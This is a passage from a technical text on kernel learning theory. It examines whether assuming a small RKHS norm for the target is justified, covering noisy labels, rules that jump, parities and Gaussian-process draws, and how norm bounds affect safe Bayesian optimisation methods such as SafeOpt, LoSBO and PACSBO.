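In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue that explanations of benign overfitting rely on the word "simplicity". Classical theorems connect the simplicity of a class of functions to good predictions, but Sterkenburg and colleagues see no comparable theorem for the low norm of a single interpolating function. The result of Koehler and colleagues is a partial counterexample, limited to Gaussian data. But for anyone who needs a guarantee on real data, Sterkenburg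 and colleagues are right that the established theory supports accepting a worse fit in exchange for simplicity. Nagarajan and Kolter say their negative results leave open whether uniform bounds work with explicit regularisation.

*Make the most of what you have* (2025) recommends considering regularisation when labels are noisy or the problem is low-dimensional. For kernels, this means adding a ridge penalty λ and including the training loss in the bound.

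A ridge helps by limiting how much label noise can increase the norm of the fitted function. The noise adds 4p(1 − p) Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + λ)² to the expected squared norm. Each term of the sum is at most 1/(4λ), so the total is at most p(1 − p)n/λ, however small the eigenvalues are. But with a ridge, the function no longer fits the correct labels exactly. If their kernel complexity is s₀, the root-mean-square misfit is at most ½√(λs₀/n).

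Hu, Li and Yu (2019), in *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*, turned this trade-off into a theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of kernel ridge regression against the correct labels is at most

½(√λ + O(1))√(s₀/n) + O(√(p/λ))/(1 − 2p),

plus terms that shrink like 1/√n up to logarithms. (They write λ² for the penalty that is λ here.) If s₀ stays bounded and λ grows like √n, every term tends to zero for any p below 1/2. So a kernel method can learn the correct rule from noisy labels, although the norm bound for its interpolant is vacuous. But s₀ depends on labels that nobody observes, so this theorem predicts what will happen and cannot certify a particular classifier.

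Hu and colleagues also show that two simple ways of training a very wide network amount to this ridge regression. One penalises how far the weights move from their starting point. The other gives every training example its own extra variable, which can absorb a wrong label and is discarded after training. The second method corresponds to the earlier modified kernel that adds λ when its two inputs are identical.

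They tested the second method on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-34, a 34-layer network, after replacing some training labels with wrong ones. The table compares the method's test accuracy at the end of training with that of ordinary training stopped at its best point. Both used squared loss.

| Share of wrong labels | Ordinary training, stopped early | With extra variables |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.9% | 94.3% |
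| 20% | 90.0% | 92.3% |
| 40% | 85.9% | 88.9% |
| 60% | 78.7% | 83.9% |

The theorem does not explain these results, because Hu and colleagues think this network was probably outside the NTK regime. The weights changed little in their smaller two-class experiments, so the theory is more likely to apply there.

We can get a certificate from noisy labels alone by using the earlier margin bound, which counts training examples with small margins as mistakes. The table applies this bound to the earlier example with nine large eigenvalues and correct labels along the top nine eigenvectors. We use λ = 100, n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and a list of 50 radii, and ignore small random fluctuations.

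| Flip rate p | Interpolant, 2√(s/n) alone | Ridge, full bound on noisy labels | Ridge, bound on correct labels if p is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 1% | 1.3 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 3.8 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 20% | 5.1 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

The ridge bound rises by only about p, because the flipped examples count as training mistakes and hardly affect the norm. This depends on the correct labels having only small components along the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. If those components were large, the ridge would remove them along with the noise, and the training term would rise. Even in this favourable example, the bound on noisy labels exceeds 1/2 at a flip rate of 40%.

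## Judging whether the target function has a small norm

A certificate computed from labelled data needs no assumption about the target function f*, because the data supply s. The assumption is needed when someone has to promise an error rate before the labels exist, or say how many examples will be enough. If ‖f*‖ ≤ R and the labels have no noise, then s ≤ R² at every sample size, and for a kernel with k(x, x) = 1 the interpolant satisfies

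0-1 error ≤ 2R/√n + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n).

With δ = 0.05, getting the error bound below 0.1 takes 58,000 examples if R = 10, as we found earlier, but 194,000 if R = 20 and 4.2 million if R = 100. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on R, and for many ordinary targets no finite R exists.

### Rules that jump

As we saw earlier, a rule that jumps between −1 and +1 inside a connected region lies in no RKHS with a continuous kernel. To see how such a jump affects s, suppose inputs lie between 0 and 1, the label is +1 above 1/2 and −1 below it, and we use the Laplace kernel with σ = 1. For inputs on a line, this kernel gives an exact formula for s, which is 1 plus a term for each pair of neighbouring inputs. A pair at distance g adds tanh(g/2) if its labels are equal and coth(g/2) if they are opposite.

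The equal pairs together add at most 1/2, and the one opposite pair adds about 2/g. If the inputs are evenly spaced, g is 1/n, so s is about 2n and the leading term 2√(s/n) is about 2.8 at every sample size. For randomly drawn inputs, s grows at the same rate on average. The classifier is still very accurate, because the interpolant changes sign halfway between the two opposite neighbours. With 10,000 evenly spaced inputs, it is wrong on at most 0.005% of the interval.

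A gap between the classes solves the problem for this kernel. If no input falls in a gap of width 0.1, the opposite pair adds at most 20, and s never exceeds about 21.5.

The same is true in higher dimensions for kernels whose RKHS is a Sobolev space. A Sobolev space of order m contains the functions whose derivatives up to order m exist in the weak sense and are square-integrable. Kanagawa and colleagues explain that Matérn kernels with smoothness parameter α generate Sobolev spaces of order α + d/2 in d dimensions. The Laplace kernel is the case α = 1/2. When a gap separates two classes in a bounded region, we can build an infinitely differentiable function that equals +1 on one class and −1 on the other. That function belongs to all of these spaces, so s stays bounded.

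If the classes touch, the margin bound can still be informative because it allows small margins on inputs near the boundary. In the threshold example, we can use a function that equals ±1 except in a band of width w around 1/2, where it rises steadily from −1 to +1. Its squared norm is about 1.5 + 2/w, and the share of inputs with margin below 1 is w. At n = 10,000, the bound is smallest when w is about 0.06. The norm is then about 6, and the full bound, with a list of 50 radii, is about 0.24.

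### Why a gap is not enough for the Gaussian kernel

Functions in the Gaussian RKHS are analytic, so their values in any small open region determine their values everywhere. This makes s diverge even when a wide gap separates the classes.

To see why, suppose that s stayed bounded as the sample grew. Each interpolant is the projection of the later ones, so the squared distance between the interpolants at two sample sizes equals the difference in s. The interpolants would therefore converge to a function f in the RKHS that fits every label. If the inputs of the positive class fill an open region, f would equal +1 throughout that region by continuity. Functions in the Gaussian RKHS are analytic, so f would then equal +1 everywhere, which contradicts the negative labels. s diverges even if every label is +1, because the Gaussian RKHS contains only functions that are square-integrable over the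 whole space, which excludes non-zero constants.

A classifier only needs margins of at least 1, though, and the Gaussian RKHS contains functions that achieve this with a finite norm. Suppose the positive inputs lie between 0.5 and 1.5 bandwidths to the right of zero and the negative inputs lie in the mirror image of that interval. With σ = 1, the function

f(x) = 1.79 [k(x, 1) − k(x, −1)]

has a margin of at least 1 on both intervals, and its squared norm is 5.6. More generally, functions in the Gaussian RKHS can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded set as closely as we like. If a gap separates the classes, some continuous function equals +2 on one and −2 on the other, and any RKHS function within 1 of it has margin at least 1.

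In this example the hard-margin SVM has a squared norm of at most 5.6 at every sample size, while s grows without limit. At n = 10,000 the uniform bound for the SVM is 0.09, and its expected error is at most 0.06% by the leave-one-out argument.

Anyone planning to use a Gaussian kernel should therefore assume that some function of norm at most R has margin at least 1 on every input that can occur, rather than that f* has a small norm. The formula at the start of this section then holds for the SVM with the same R. For other kernels, too, this assumption is weaker than assuming that f* has a small norm, because a function that equals the labels has margin 1.

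### Smoothness and dimension

The Sobolev order α + d/2 rises with the input dimension d, so the target must be smoother to belong to the kernel's function space. Under the Laplace kernel, it needs one square-integrable derivative in one dimension but about fifty in a hundred dimensions. Narrowing the gap between the classes also raises the norm more in higher dimensions. With the same kernel, a flat boundary and a gap of width w much narrower than the bandwidth, the squared norm of a function that equals ±1 on either side grows roughly like 1/wᵈ. Halving the gap therefore doubles the squared norm in one dimension and multiplies it by about a thousand in ten.

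Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019), in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, compared this assumption with real data. They used kernel regression to tell odd digits from even ones on MNIST, and to separate two groups of five classes on CIFAR-10. The squared error fell like n^(−0.4) on MNIST and n^(−0.1) on CIFAR-10, with nearly the same exponents for the Gaussian and Laplace kernels. They note that the usual guarantee for a target in the RKHS is an exponent of 1/2, whatever the dimension. Both measured exponents are smaller than that, but larger than 1/d (about 0.001 for MNIST's 784 pixels), the most that is guaranteed if the target is only assumed to be Lipschitz.

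These exponents also give a lower bound on how fast s grows. By Liang and Recht's identity, s is at least the sum of the successive interpolants' squared prediction errors. If those errors fall like n^(−0.4) on MNIST, their sum, and therefore s, grows at least like n^0.6. The same calculation gives at least n^0.9 on CIFAR-10. The leading term 2√(s/n) then falls no faster than n^(−0.2) on MNIST and n^(−0.05) on CIFAR-10. Halving it would take four times as much data under the small-norm assumption, but at these rates it takes at least 32 times as much on MNIST and about a million times as much on CIFAR-10. Spigler and colleagues fitted the exponents only over the last tenfold increase in sample size, so s could still level off beyond that range.

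They explain why learning is possible by measuring how quickly the distance between nearest neighbours shrinks as the sample grows. This gives an effective dimension of about 15 for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10, which makes the smoothness requirement far milder than the number of pixels suggests, but it still seems too strong. For random targets of a given smoothness, their theory predicts that the exponent is twice the smoothness divided by the dimension, provided the kernel is not too sensitive to smoothness. The measured exponents correspond to a smoothness of about 3 for MNIST and 1.75 for CIFAR-10, while the Laplace RKHS requires 8 and 18. The comparison is rough because the theory concerns real-valued Gaussian targets, not ±1 labels.

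### Parities

Some rules that are easy to describe have a very large norm. Suppose each input is a string of m bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the bits in some fixed subset S. This rule, χ_S, is called a parity, and there are 2ᵐ parities. For any kernel with k(x, x) ≤ 1, at least one parity requires a norm of 2^(m/2) or more, even if we ask only for margin 1.

The proof is short. Let μ_S be the average of χ_S(x)k(·, x) over all inputs x. If f has margin at least 1 for the parity χ_S, then

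1 ≤ E[χ_S(x)f(x)] = ⟨f, μ_S⟩ ≤ ‖f‖ ‖μ_S‖.

In the sum of ‖μ_S‖² over all 2ᵐ subsets, the products χ_S(x)χ_S(x′) cancel unless x = x′. The sum therefore equals the average of k(x, x), which is at most 1. So some μ_S has a squared norm of at most 2^(−m), and for that S, f must have a squared norm of at least 2ᵐ. With 30 bits, the norm of f is at least 32,768. The term 2B/√n then falls below 1/2 only after 17 billion examples, 16 times the number of different inputs.

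The kernel determines which parities have large norms. Under a Gaussian kernel with 30 bits and σ² = 30, the squared norm is about 80 for a rule that copies one bit, 2,400 for a product of two bits and 72,000 for a product of three. The product of all 30 bits has a squared norm above a billion at every bandwidth. The kernel χ_S(x)χ_S(x′) would give the parity on the subset S a norm of 1, but to choose it we would need to know S in advance.

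Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020), in *Approximate is Good Enough*, proved that approximating the rule does not avoid this difficulty. They measure loss as half the squared error, so a function that always outputs zero has a loss of 1/2. To reach an expected loss of ε on every parity of m bits, a method that combines fixed or random features needs at least (1 − 2ε)2ᵐ of them. A kernel method trained on n examples produces a weighted sum of n bumps, so it needs at least that many examples. For 30 bits and ε = 1/4, it needs over 500 million examples, whereas solving linear equations modulo 2 finds the parity from a little more than 30 noise-free ones.

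Their theorem concerns squared loss, and nothing so strong was known for the 0-1 error. Kamath and colleagues show that proving a comparable bound for an explicit class of rules would prove a lower bound on the size of certain two-layer circuits, which is a long-standing open problem in complexity theory. They prove a much weaker result for the 0-1 error. If the label copies one unknown bit out of m, a kernel method needs a number of examples proportional to m, while a direct search needs about log m. So an exponentially large norm makes the norm bound vacuous, but it does not imply that the predicted signs will be wrong.

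### A single neuron

A neuron that outputs max(⟨w, x⟩ + b, 0) is the smallest possible ReLU network, and gradient-based training can learn one from Gaussian inputs. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, proved that methods with fixed features can fail at this. Their theorem covers any distribution over r features chosen without knowledge of the neuron, including the bumps of a kernel centred on random training inputs. For some neuron with ‖w‖ = d³ and |b| ≤ 6d⁴ + 1, with high probability, a weighted sum of the features has a squared error of at most 1/50 only if

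r × (largest weight) ≥ exp(cd)/(200d⁴),

where c is a positive constant.

The proof sums about 6d² neurons into a wave that oscillates along the direction w. For a random direction, the wave is almost uncorrelated with any fixed function, so features chosen in advance can match it only with huge weights. If small weights were enough to match every neuron, they would also be enough to match the sum, so matching some neuron must require huge weights. The averaging argument used for parities also applies to RKHS functions here, and shows that matching some neuron requires a norm exponential in d.

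Yehudai and Shamir conjectured that the number of features must be exponential even with large weights. Kamath and colleagues proved this. By the same reasoning as for parities, a kernel method therefore needs exponentially many training examples.

However, these neurons are very steep. If we divide the neuron in the first theorem by d³ to give it a weight vector of length 1, the required squared error falls from 1/50 to 1/(50d⁶). In 100 dimensions that is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The theorem therefore rules out a moderate norm only for extremely accurate approximations of an ordinary neuron, and a rough approximation might still have one. For classification, where only the sign matters, the theorem is a weaker reason than the parities to doubt that the target has a small norm.

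### Draws from a Gaussian process

Many people who use kernels describe their beliefs about f* with a Gaussian process. This is a random function whose values at any n inputs follow a joint normal distribution, here with mean zero and covariance matrix K. If f* really is such a draw and we observe it without noise, then

E[s] = E[yᵀK⁻¹y] = tr(K⁻¹K) = n.

s follows a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom, so at n = 10,000 it lies between about 9,700 and 10,300 with probability 95%. If the draw had a finite norm, s would never exceed ‖f*‖² at any sample size. But s grows without limit as n increases, so the draw lies outside the RKHS with probability 1. The exception is a kernel with a finite-dimensional RKHS, for which K has no inverse once n exceeds the dimension.

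Someone who believes this prior therefore cannot consistently assume that the target has a small norm under the same kernel. The same conflict appears when we fit the overall scale of the covariance. If we replace K by aK and choose a by maximum likelihood on noise-free labels, we get a = s/n. For an interpolant's bound to be below 1/2 at n = 10,000, s must be below about 527, so a must be below 0.053. Typical draws from the prior would then have values of size about 0.23, although the labels have size 1. If the fitted scale is near 1, s is close to n and the norm bound is vacuous.

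Kanagawa and colleagues argue that the two ways of modelling do not contradict each other, because a draw belongs to an RKHS "slightly larger" than that of its own kernel. For a Matérn kernel, the RKHS has Sobolev order α + d/2, while the draws have order just below α, a difference of about 50 derivatives in 100 dimensions. They also show that kernel ridge regression with a suitable penalty learns such draws from noisy data at the best possible rate. This is a good defence of using the kernel for regression, but the norm bound still does not apply to the draws, because it requires ‖f*‖ to be finite in the original RKHS.

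### Targets with a small norm

Assuming a small norm is reasonable for some targets. Arora and colleagues' limits for polynomials under the kernel of a wide two-layer network are moderate when the degree is low and the coefficients are small. Yehudai and Shamir also prove that stochastic gradient descent on a wide network does nearly as well as the best polynomial of bounded degree and coefficients, but the constants in their theorem make it useless for planning. For linear functions of 10 inputs with coefficients of at most 1, the theorem requires at least 83 billion training steps, each with a new example, to come within 0.1 of the best loss.

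Building the problem's structure into the kernel can also lower the norm. Favero (2025) reports in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* that infinitely wide convolutional networks can avoid the usual dependence on dimension if the target is local, meaning it depends on small patches of the input. A simple version is a kernel that adds up Laplace kernels on 3 × 3 patches of an image. Its functions are sums of functions of nine pixels each. For a 28 × 28 image, this reduces the smoothness requirement from about 390 derivatives to 5, provided the target also has this form.

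The Gaussian and Matérn kernels can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, and this is a more common defence. But their function spaces may not contain the function itself, and the norm of the approximation can then grow without limit as the accuracy improves. In the threshold example, getting all but a fraction w of the inputs right with margin 1 takes a squared norm of about 2/w. The approximation property ensures that some finite R exists for each level of accuracy, but a guarantee about sample size requires the value of R.

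This distinction matters in *Uniform Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Vakili, Bromberg and colleagues, 2021). The paper assumes that f* lies in the RKHS of the NTK and bounds the largest error |f(x) − f̂(x)| over the unit sphere. It proves that for networks with more than two layers, this RKHS contains the same functions as that of a Matérn kernel, which for ReLU networks is the Laplace kernel. Because these functions can approximate almost all continuous functions, the paper concludes that the NTK gives "a very general class of models".

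The theorem requires membership, however, and for ReLU networks with d inputs that means about d/2 square-integrable derivatives. Even then the guaranteed rate is slow. Up to a constant, the error is at most

n^(−1/(2d)) (ln n)^((d+1)/(2d)).

With d = 10 and a constant of 1, the bound is 2.1 at n = 10,000. If f* equals ±1, the bound guarantees correct signs only once it falls below 1, which takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ examples. The theorem also assumes that someone selects each training input to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible, so the inputs must cover the sphere almost evenly. Vakili and colleagues point out that smoother activation functions give faster rates only because the RKHS is smaller.

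### Replacing membership with a smoothness index

Statisticians have a weaker assumption for targets outside the RKHS, which is the misspecified case. Let eᵢ be the eigenfunctions of the kernel for the given input distribution, μᵢ their eigenvalues, and cᵢ the coefficients of the target, so that f* = Σ cᵢeᵢ. The target belongs to the RKHS if Σ cᵢ²/μᵢ is finite. A source condition with index θ requires only that

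Σ cᵢ²/μᵢ^θ is finite.

At θ = 1 the condition requires the function to belong to the kernel's function space, and at θ = 0 it allows any function with a finite mean square. Values in between define interpolation spaces, which contain rougher functions as θ falls.

If the eigenvalues decay like i^(−β), the best possible rate for squared error with noisy labels is n^(−θβ/(θβ+1)). At θ = 1, this is the rate Wu derived for kernel ridge regression. A rule that jumps across a smooth boundary has a Sobolev order just below 1/2 in any dimension. Under the Laplace kernel, β = (d + 1)/d and such a rule has θ just below 1/(d + 1), so the rate is about n^(−1/(d+1)). Draws from a Gaussian process with the Laplace kernel have the same θ and rate.

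So a discontinuous target is learnable even though its norm is infinite, but the guarantee improves more slowly with more data in higher dimensions. To halve the guaranteed squared error, we need about four times as much data in one dimension and about 2,000 times as much in ten.

Theory has only recently covered this case for random features, a widely used fast method. Kernel ridge regression takes on the order of n³ operations, and random features reduce this to nM² by replacing the kernel with M randomly drawn functions. Earlier analyses required θ + 1/β ≥ 1, and a function with a jump falls just short of this under the Laplace kernel. Wang (2026), in *On the Optimality of Random Features under General Conditions*, proved the optimal rate whenever θ + 1/β > α₀, where α₀ lies between 1/β and 1 and is smaller when functions well outside the RKHS are still bounded. For Sobolev-type kernels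 and inputs spread fairly evenly over a region, α₀ equals 1/β, so the result covers every θ above 0. Wang also extends the result to noise with occasional extreme values, which matters for regression but not for ±1 labels, though the rate then requires a larger minimum sample.

A source condition supports a claim about how fast the error will fall, but a claim that the error will be below 0.1 at n = 10,000 also requires a bound on the constant in the rate. That constant depends on the size of Σ cᵢ²/μᵢ^θ, which is another unknown norm.

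### Plotting s against n

With some labelled data, we can check whether s behaves as the assumption predicts. The Cholesky factorisation gives the whole curve of s against n with almost no extra computation. On logarithmic axes, growth in proportion to n appears as a line of slope 1. The table lists what to expect for a kernel with k(x, x) = 1.

| Situation | Growth of s |
|---|---|
| Target in the RKHS, no label noise | levels off at or below ‖f*‖² |
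| Classes that touch, Laplace kernel | roughly proportional to n |
| Draw from a Gaussian process with covariance k | n |
| Labels flipped with probability p | at least 4p(1 − p)n on average |
| Interpolant's squared error falling like n^(−a), with a < 1 | at least like n^(1−a) |

A slope near 1 counts against the assumption, but either a rough target or noisy labels could cause it. The individual increases in s can help distinguish the two. If the classes touch, the largest increases come from examples near the boundary, while random labelling mistakes produce large increases wherever they occur. With a Gaussian kernel, s also grows when the problem is easy, so the squared norm of the hard-margin SVM is a better quantity to plot.

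A plateau does not prove the assumption, because later examples may reveal parts of the target that the sample did not cover. A single curve can also level off by chance. In the threshold example with randomly drawn inputs, s jumps only when a new input lands between the closest inputs on either side of the boundary. There is a 1/4 chance that none does while the sample doubles, even though s grows in proportion to n on average. We should average the curve over many random subsets of the data and be suspicious of a plateau that covers less than a factor of ten in n.

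A second check measures how quickly the components of the labels along the eigenvectors of K shrink. Spigler and colleagues did this for their two image tasks and predicted error exponents of 0.36 for MNIST and 0.07 for CIFAR-10, close to the measured 0.4 and 0.1. Such a prediction is a better basis than an assumed R for planning how much data to collect, but it is not a guarantee, which would require a numerical limit on the norm. Estimating that limit from data requires further assumptions.

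## Estimating a norm bound when safety depends on it

Safe Bayesian optimisation tunes a machine, such as a drone's flight controller, by trying one setting at a time, and it may try only settings that it can certify as safe. An assumed bound on the norm of the unknown target function f determines which settings it can certify. The guarantee concerns the values of f rather than the 0-1 error of a classifier, but it rests on the same assumption as in the previous section, that f lies in the RKHS of a known kernel and ‖f‖ ≤ B for a known number B.

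Let f(x) be the machine's performance at setting x, and call x safe if f(x) is at least some threshold. Each trial gives a noisy measurement of f at one setting. The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from one or more settings known to be safe and repeats these steps:

1. Fit the measurements with Gaussian process regression, which gives the same function as kernel ridge regression.
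2. Compute a band around the fitted function that contains f at every setting and every step with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. Mark a setting as safe if the band shows that f is above the threshold there. The original version also uses a limit on how fast f can change.
4. Among the marked settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe region, try the one where the band is widest.

### How the assumed norm sets the safe region

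Without noise, the band follows from facts we already have. The difference between f and the interpolant f̂ has squared norm ‖f‖² − s. Its value at x is its inner product with the part of the bump k(·, x) that is orthogonal to the bumps at the tested settings. That part has length d(x), the same distance as in Liang and Recht's identity. By Cauchy–Schwarz,

|f(x) − f̂(x)| ≤ d(x) √(B² − s).

Suppose the threshold is 0, the kernel is Gaussian, and the only measurement so far is f = 1. At a setting with similarity ρ to the tested one, f̂ = ρ and d = √(1 − ρ²), so the bottom of the band stays above 0 only if ρ ≥ √(1 − 1/B²). The algorithm can therefore move 0.54 bandwidths from the tested setting if B = 2, 0.10 if B = 10, and 0.02 if B = 50.

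With noise, the half-width of the band is βv(x), where v(x) is the standard deviation that Gaussian process regression gives for f(x), and

β = B + (ν/√λ) √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

Here ν limits the size of the noise and λ is the ridge penalty. This bound comes from Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, recommend it because a computer can evaluate it directly. (Their printed formula doubles the log-determinant, which makes the band wider than necessary but still valid.)

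In their main comparison, ν, λ and δ are all 0.01. The second term of β is then 0.37 after one measurement and at most about 1.0 after 20, so if B = 10, it makes up nearly all of β. The band now has some width even at the tested setting, where v is about 0.1. If the measurement there is 1 and B = 10, the bottom of the band is at −0.04, so the algorithm cannot yet certify any nearby setting.

### What a wrong number does

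*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reports that most practical applications avoid the problem by setting β to a constant such as 2 or 3, and that this often invalidates the guarantee, although it may still produce cautious behaviour. In the setting above, β = 2 leaves at most 1.6 for B.

To measure the consequences, Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 random functions of norm 10. They gave it either a fixed β or an assumed norm B, with δ = 0.01. Final performance is the chosen setting's margin above the threshold, as a share of the largest margin any setting could achieve.

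| Safety rule | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| B = 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| B = 20 | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |

The guarantee is supposed to hold for each function. With B = 2.5, only a quarter of the true norm, an average of 0.86% of runs tried an unsafe setting, which is within the 1% that δ allows, but on the worst function 1,338 of the 10,000 runs did. Someone tuning a single machine cannot know whether it resembles that function. Good results on other machines would not rule this out, since most of the 100 functions led to few unsafe runs.

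A very large B is safe but soon becomes too restrictive to be useful. Even the correct value stopped 30% of runs from starting, and doubling it raised that to 68%.

The bound B also has to match the kernel. When Fiedler and colleagues kept the true norm but made the kernel's length scale four times too long, about a tenth of the runs were unsafe. (They report 12.57% over all functions and 9.43% for the worst function, which cannot both be right.) The same function has a different norm under the stretched kernel, so a B that was correct for the original kernel is no longer a valid bound.

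### Why engineering knowledge does not supply B

Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the many exact formulas for an RKHS norm to see whether any could turn ordinary prior knowledge into a value for B. Some formulas define the norm as the largest value of a quantity over all finite sets of points, so any particular set gives only a lower bound. They also need exact function values, which nobody has in advance. Others write the norm as a weighted sum over the kernel's eigenfunctions, or as an integral that penalises high frequencies. These show what makes a norm large, but an engineer who knows that a reactor warms by at most two degrees per turn of a valve cannot put that fact into them. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that, to their knowledge, nobody can at present derive a numerical bound from realistic assumptions except in trivial cases. For the same reason, users cannot tell which values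 of B are cautious.

Intuition is little help in estimating a norm, even for simple functions. On the interval from −1 to 1, sin(2πx) has a norm of 4.5 under the Laplace kernel, and 21 and 65 under the next two smoother Matérn kernels. The function |x| has a norm of 1.5 under the Laplace kernel and no finite norm under the other two.

This difficulty gets less attention elsewhere because most kernel methods do not take B as an input. A proof that a support vector machine learns at a certain rate may assume that the target has a finite norm, but running the program does not require the norm's value. SafeOpt needs a value for B before its first trial, and tuning B would risk unsafe trials.

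*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), a later summary, therefore calls membership in the RKHS "in most cases a harmless assumption", but a known bound on the norm "a severe limitation". The 2024 paper is more cautious about membership, because even within the Gaussian family a bandwidth that is too wide can exclude the target. Assuming membership is also much less harmless for classification, as we saw in the previous section.

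*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) and *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) relax the assumptions about noise but still assume that the norm, or a bound on it, is known.

### Using a limit on the slope instead

Fiedler and colleagues propose an alternative called LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation). It assumes that f changes by at most L per unit of distance and that no measurement is off by more than E. If a trial at x gives the value y, then f(x) is at least y − E, and so

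f(x′) ≥ y − E − L × (distance from x to x′).

The algorithm marks x′ as safe if the right-hand side is at least the threshold. This guarantee holds with certainty, not just with high probability. The algorithm still uses Gaussian process regression to choose which safe setting to try next, but β no longer affects safety, so users can tune it freely.

For a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth σ, a function with norm at most B has slope at most B/σ, but a bound on the slope does not bound the norm. LoSBO assumes a bound L on the slope of f rather than on its norm, so it assumes less about f. The slope bound is also easier to discuss with an engineer, because L has physical units, such as degrees per turn of a valve.

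On the same 100 functions, LoSBO had no unsafe runs, 0.018% of its runs failed to start, and its final performance was 90.9%, the best of all the methods. However, Fiedler and colleagues computed L from the true functions and added 10%, which nobody could do for a real machine. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* notes that finding a valid L is not trivial and suggests a sensitivity analysis or a simulation. There is also no proof that LoSBO eventually finds the best setting it could safely reach.

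### Why data alone cannot give an upper limit

The other response is to keep B and estimate it from the measurements. Let r = f − f̂ be the part of the target that the interpolant misses, which is zero at every tested setting. As before,

‖f‖² = s + ‖r‖².

The data determine s but contain no information about r. We can construct an example of r by taking the bump at any untested setting z, subtracting its projection onto the span of the tested bumps, and multiplying the result by any number c. The norm of this function is |c|d(z), which we can make as large as we like without changing any measurement. A method that computes B from the data returns the same B for every c, so B will be too low when |c| is large enough.

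Collecting more data restricts r further but never removes the problem, so every method for estimating an upper bound must assume something about how f behaves where nobody has measured it.

### Estimating the norm with random functions

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, make this assumption by simulating functions that could have produced the data. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A small neural network guesses the norm from the norm of the fitted function and the density of the measurements. They train it on simulated runs of SafeOpt with functions whose norms they know.
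2. The computer generates random functions that pass through the measurements, up to noise. Each is a sum of N bumps, and the coefficients not needed to fit the data are random numbers between −a and a.
3. The guess passes if it is at least the average norm of these functions plus a margin for sampling error, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality.
4. If the guess fails, the computer generates more random functions, up to a maximum, and then multiplies the guess by a safety factor.

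By the theorem, a guess that passes is at least ‖f‖ with probability 1 − δ if ‖f‖ is no larger than the expected norm of the random functions. The probability therefore covers only the error from averaging a finite number of simulated functions. Generating a million of them would nearly eliminate that error but provide no further evidence that the assumption about ‖f‖ is true. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail, especially if the true norm is very large, the measurements are few and a is too small.

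We can see what the user is really choosing by splitting each random function into f̂ and a remainder, as we did for f. Ignoring noise, the average squared norm after t measurements is

s + (N − t)(a²/3) × (average of d² over the settings).

The user chooses N and a, while s and d come from the measurements. With 100 bumps, a = 1 and a true norm of 1, the smallest guess that could pass fell from 5.71 after 5 measurements to 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

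Tokmak and colleagues tested *PACSBO* on a function of norm 2. SafeOpt with B = 10 explored more slowly than *PACSBO*, and with B = 0.4 it tried an unsafe setting. *PACSBO* stayed safe even with a = 0.04. With such small coefficients, the random functions probably violated the theorem's assumption. If so, the guarantee did not apply, and the neural network's estimate kept the run safe. *PACSBO* also tuned a controller that balances a real pendulum, with no failures in 15 trials.

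A year later, *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) replaced the average with a high percentile. The method generates 1,000 random functions through the data, discards those with the largest norms, and takes the largest norm that remains. A neural network's estimate can only raise this value. If the true norm is a draw from the same distribution as the random ones, it exceeds this value with probability at most γ. The procedure also allows a probability κ that the 1,000 functions are unrepresentative. With γ = 0.1 and κ = 0.01, it can discard about 78 functions.

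This assumption is easier to interpret than the earlier one, but it is just as strong. Tokmak and colleagues say that it puts a prior on f and that their setting is essentially Bayesian, although they are tuning a single fixed machine. They defend it by pointing out that SafeOpt's assumption also restricts f, and does so without using the data. They use 500 bumps with a = 1, which they say allows norms of up to 500. But by the formula above, the typical norm before any measurements is about 13, and a function of norm 50 would almost never appear.

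The proof also has a gap, because it covers all iterations at once by using the smallest estimate so far. If each estimate is too low with probability 10%, the smallest of 30 can be too low much more often. Dividing γ and κ by the number of iterations would close the gap, but would require more random functions and give a larger B.

In tests on 200 artificial functions with norms between 1 and 10, the estimate was too low only twice, although these functions were sums of randomly placed bumps, much like the ones the method generates. For a function of norm 5, SafeOpt was unsafe with B = 1 and failed to find the best setting with B = 25, while the new algorithm stayed safe and found the best setting. The new algorithm also improved controllers with up to eight settings for six simulated machines, and a controller for a real pendulum over 30 trials, with no unsafe trials in either case.

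Both algorithms also estimate separate norms for small regions around the tested settings, which accounts for part of their advantage. A controller can go from barely stable to barely unstable when a setting changes in the fourth decimal place, so the norm over the whole range may be very large because of regions the algorithm is designed to avoid.

### Extrapolating from finer grids

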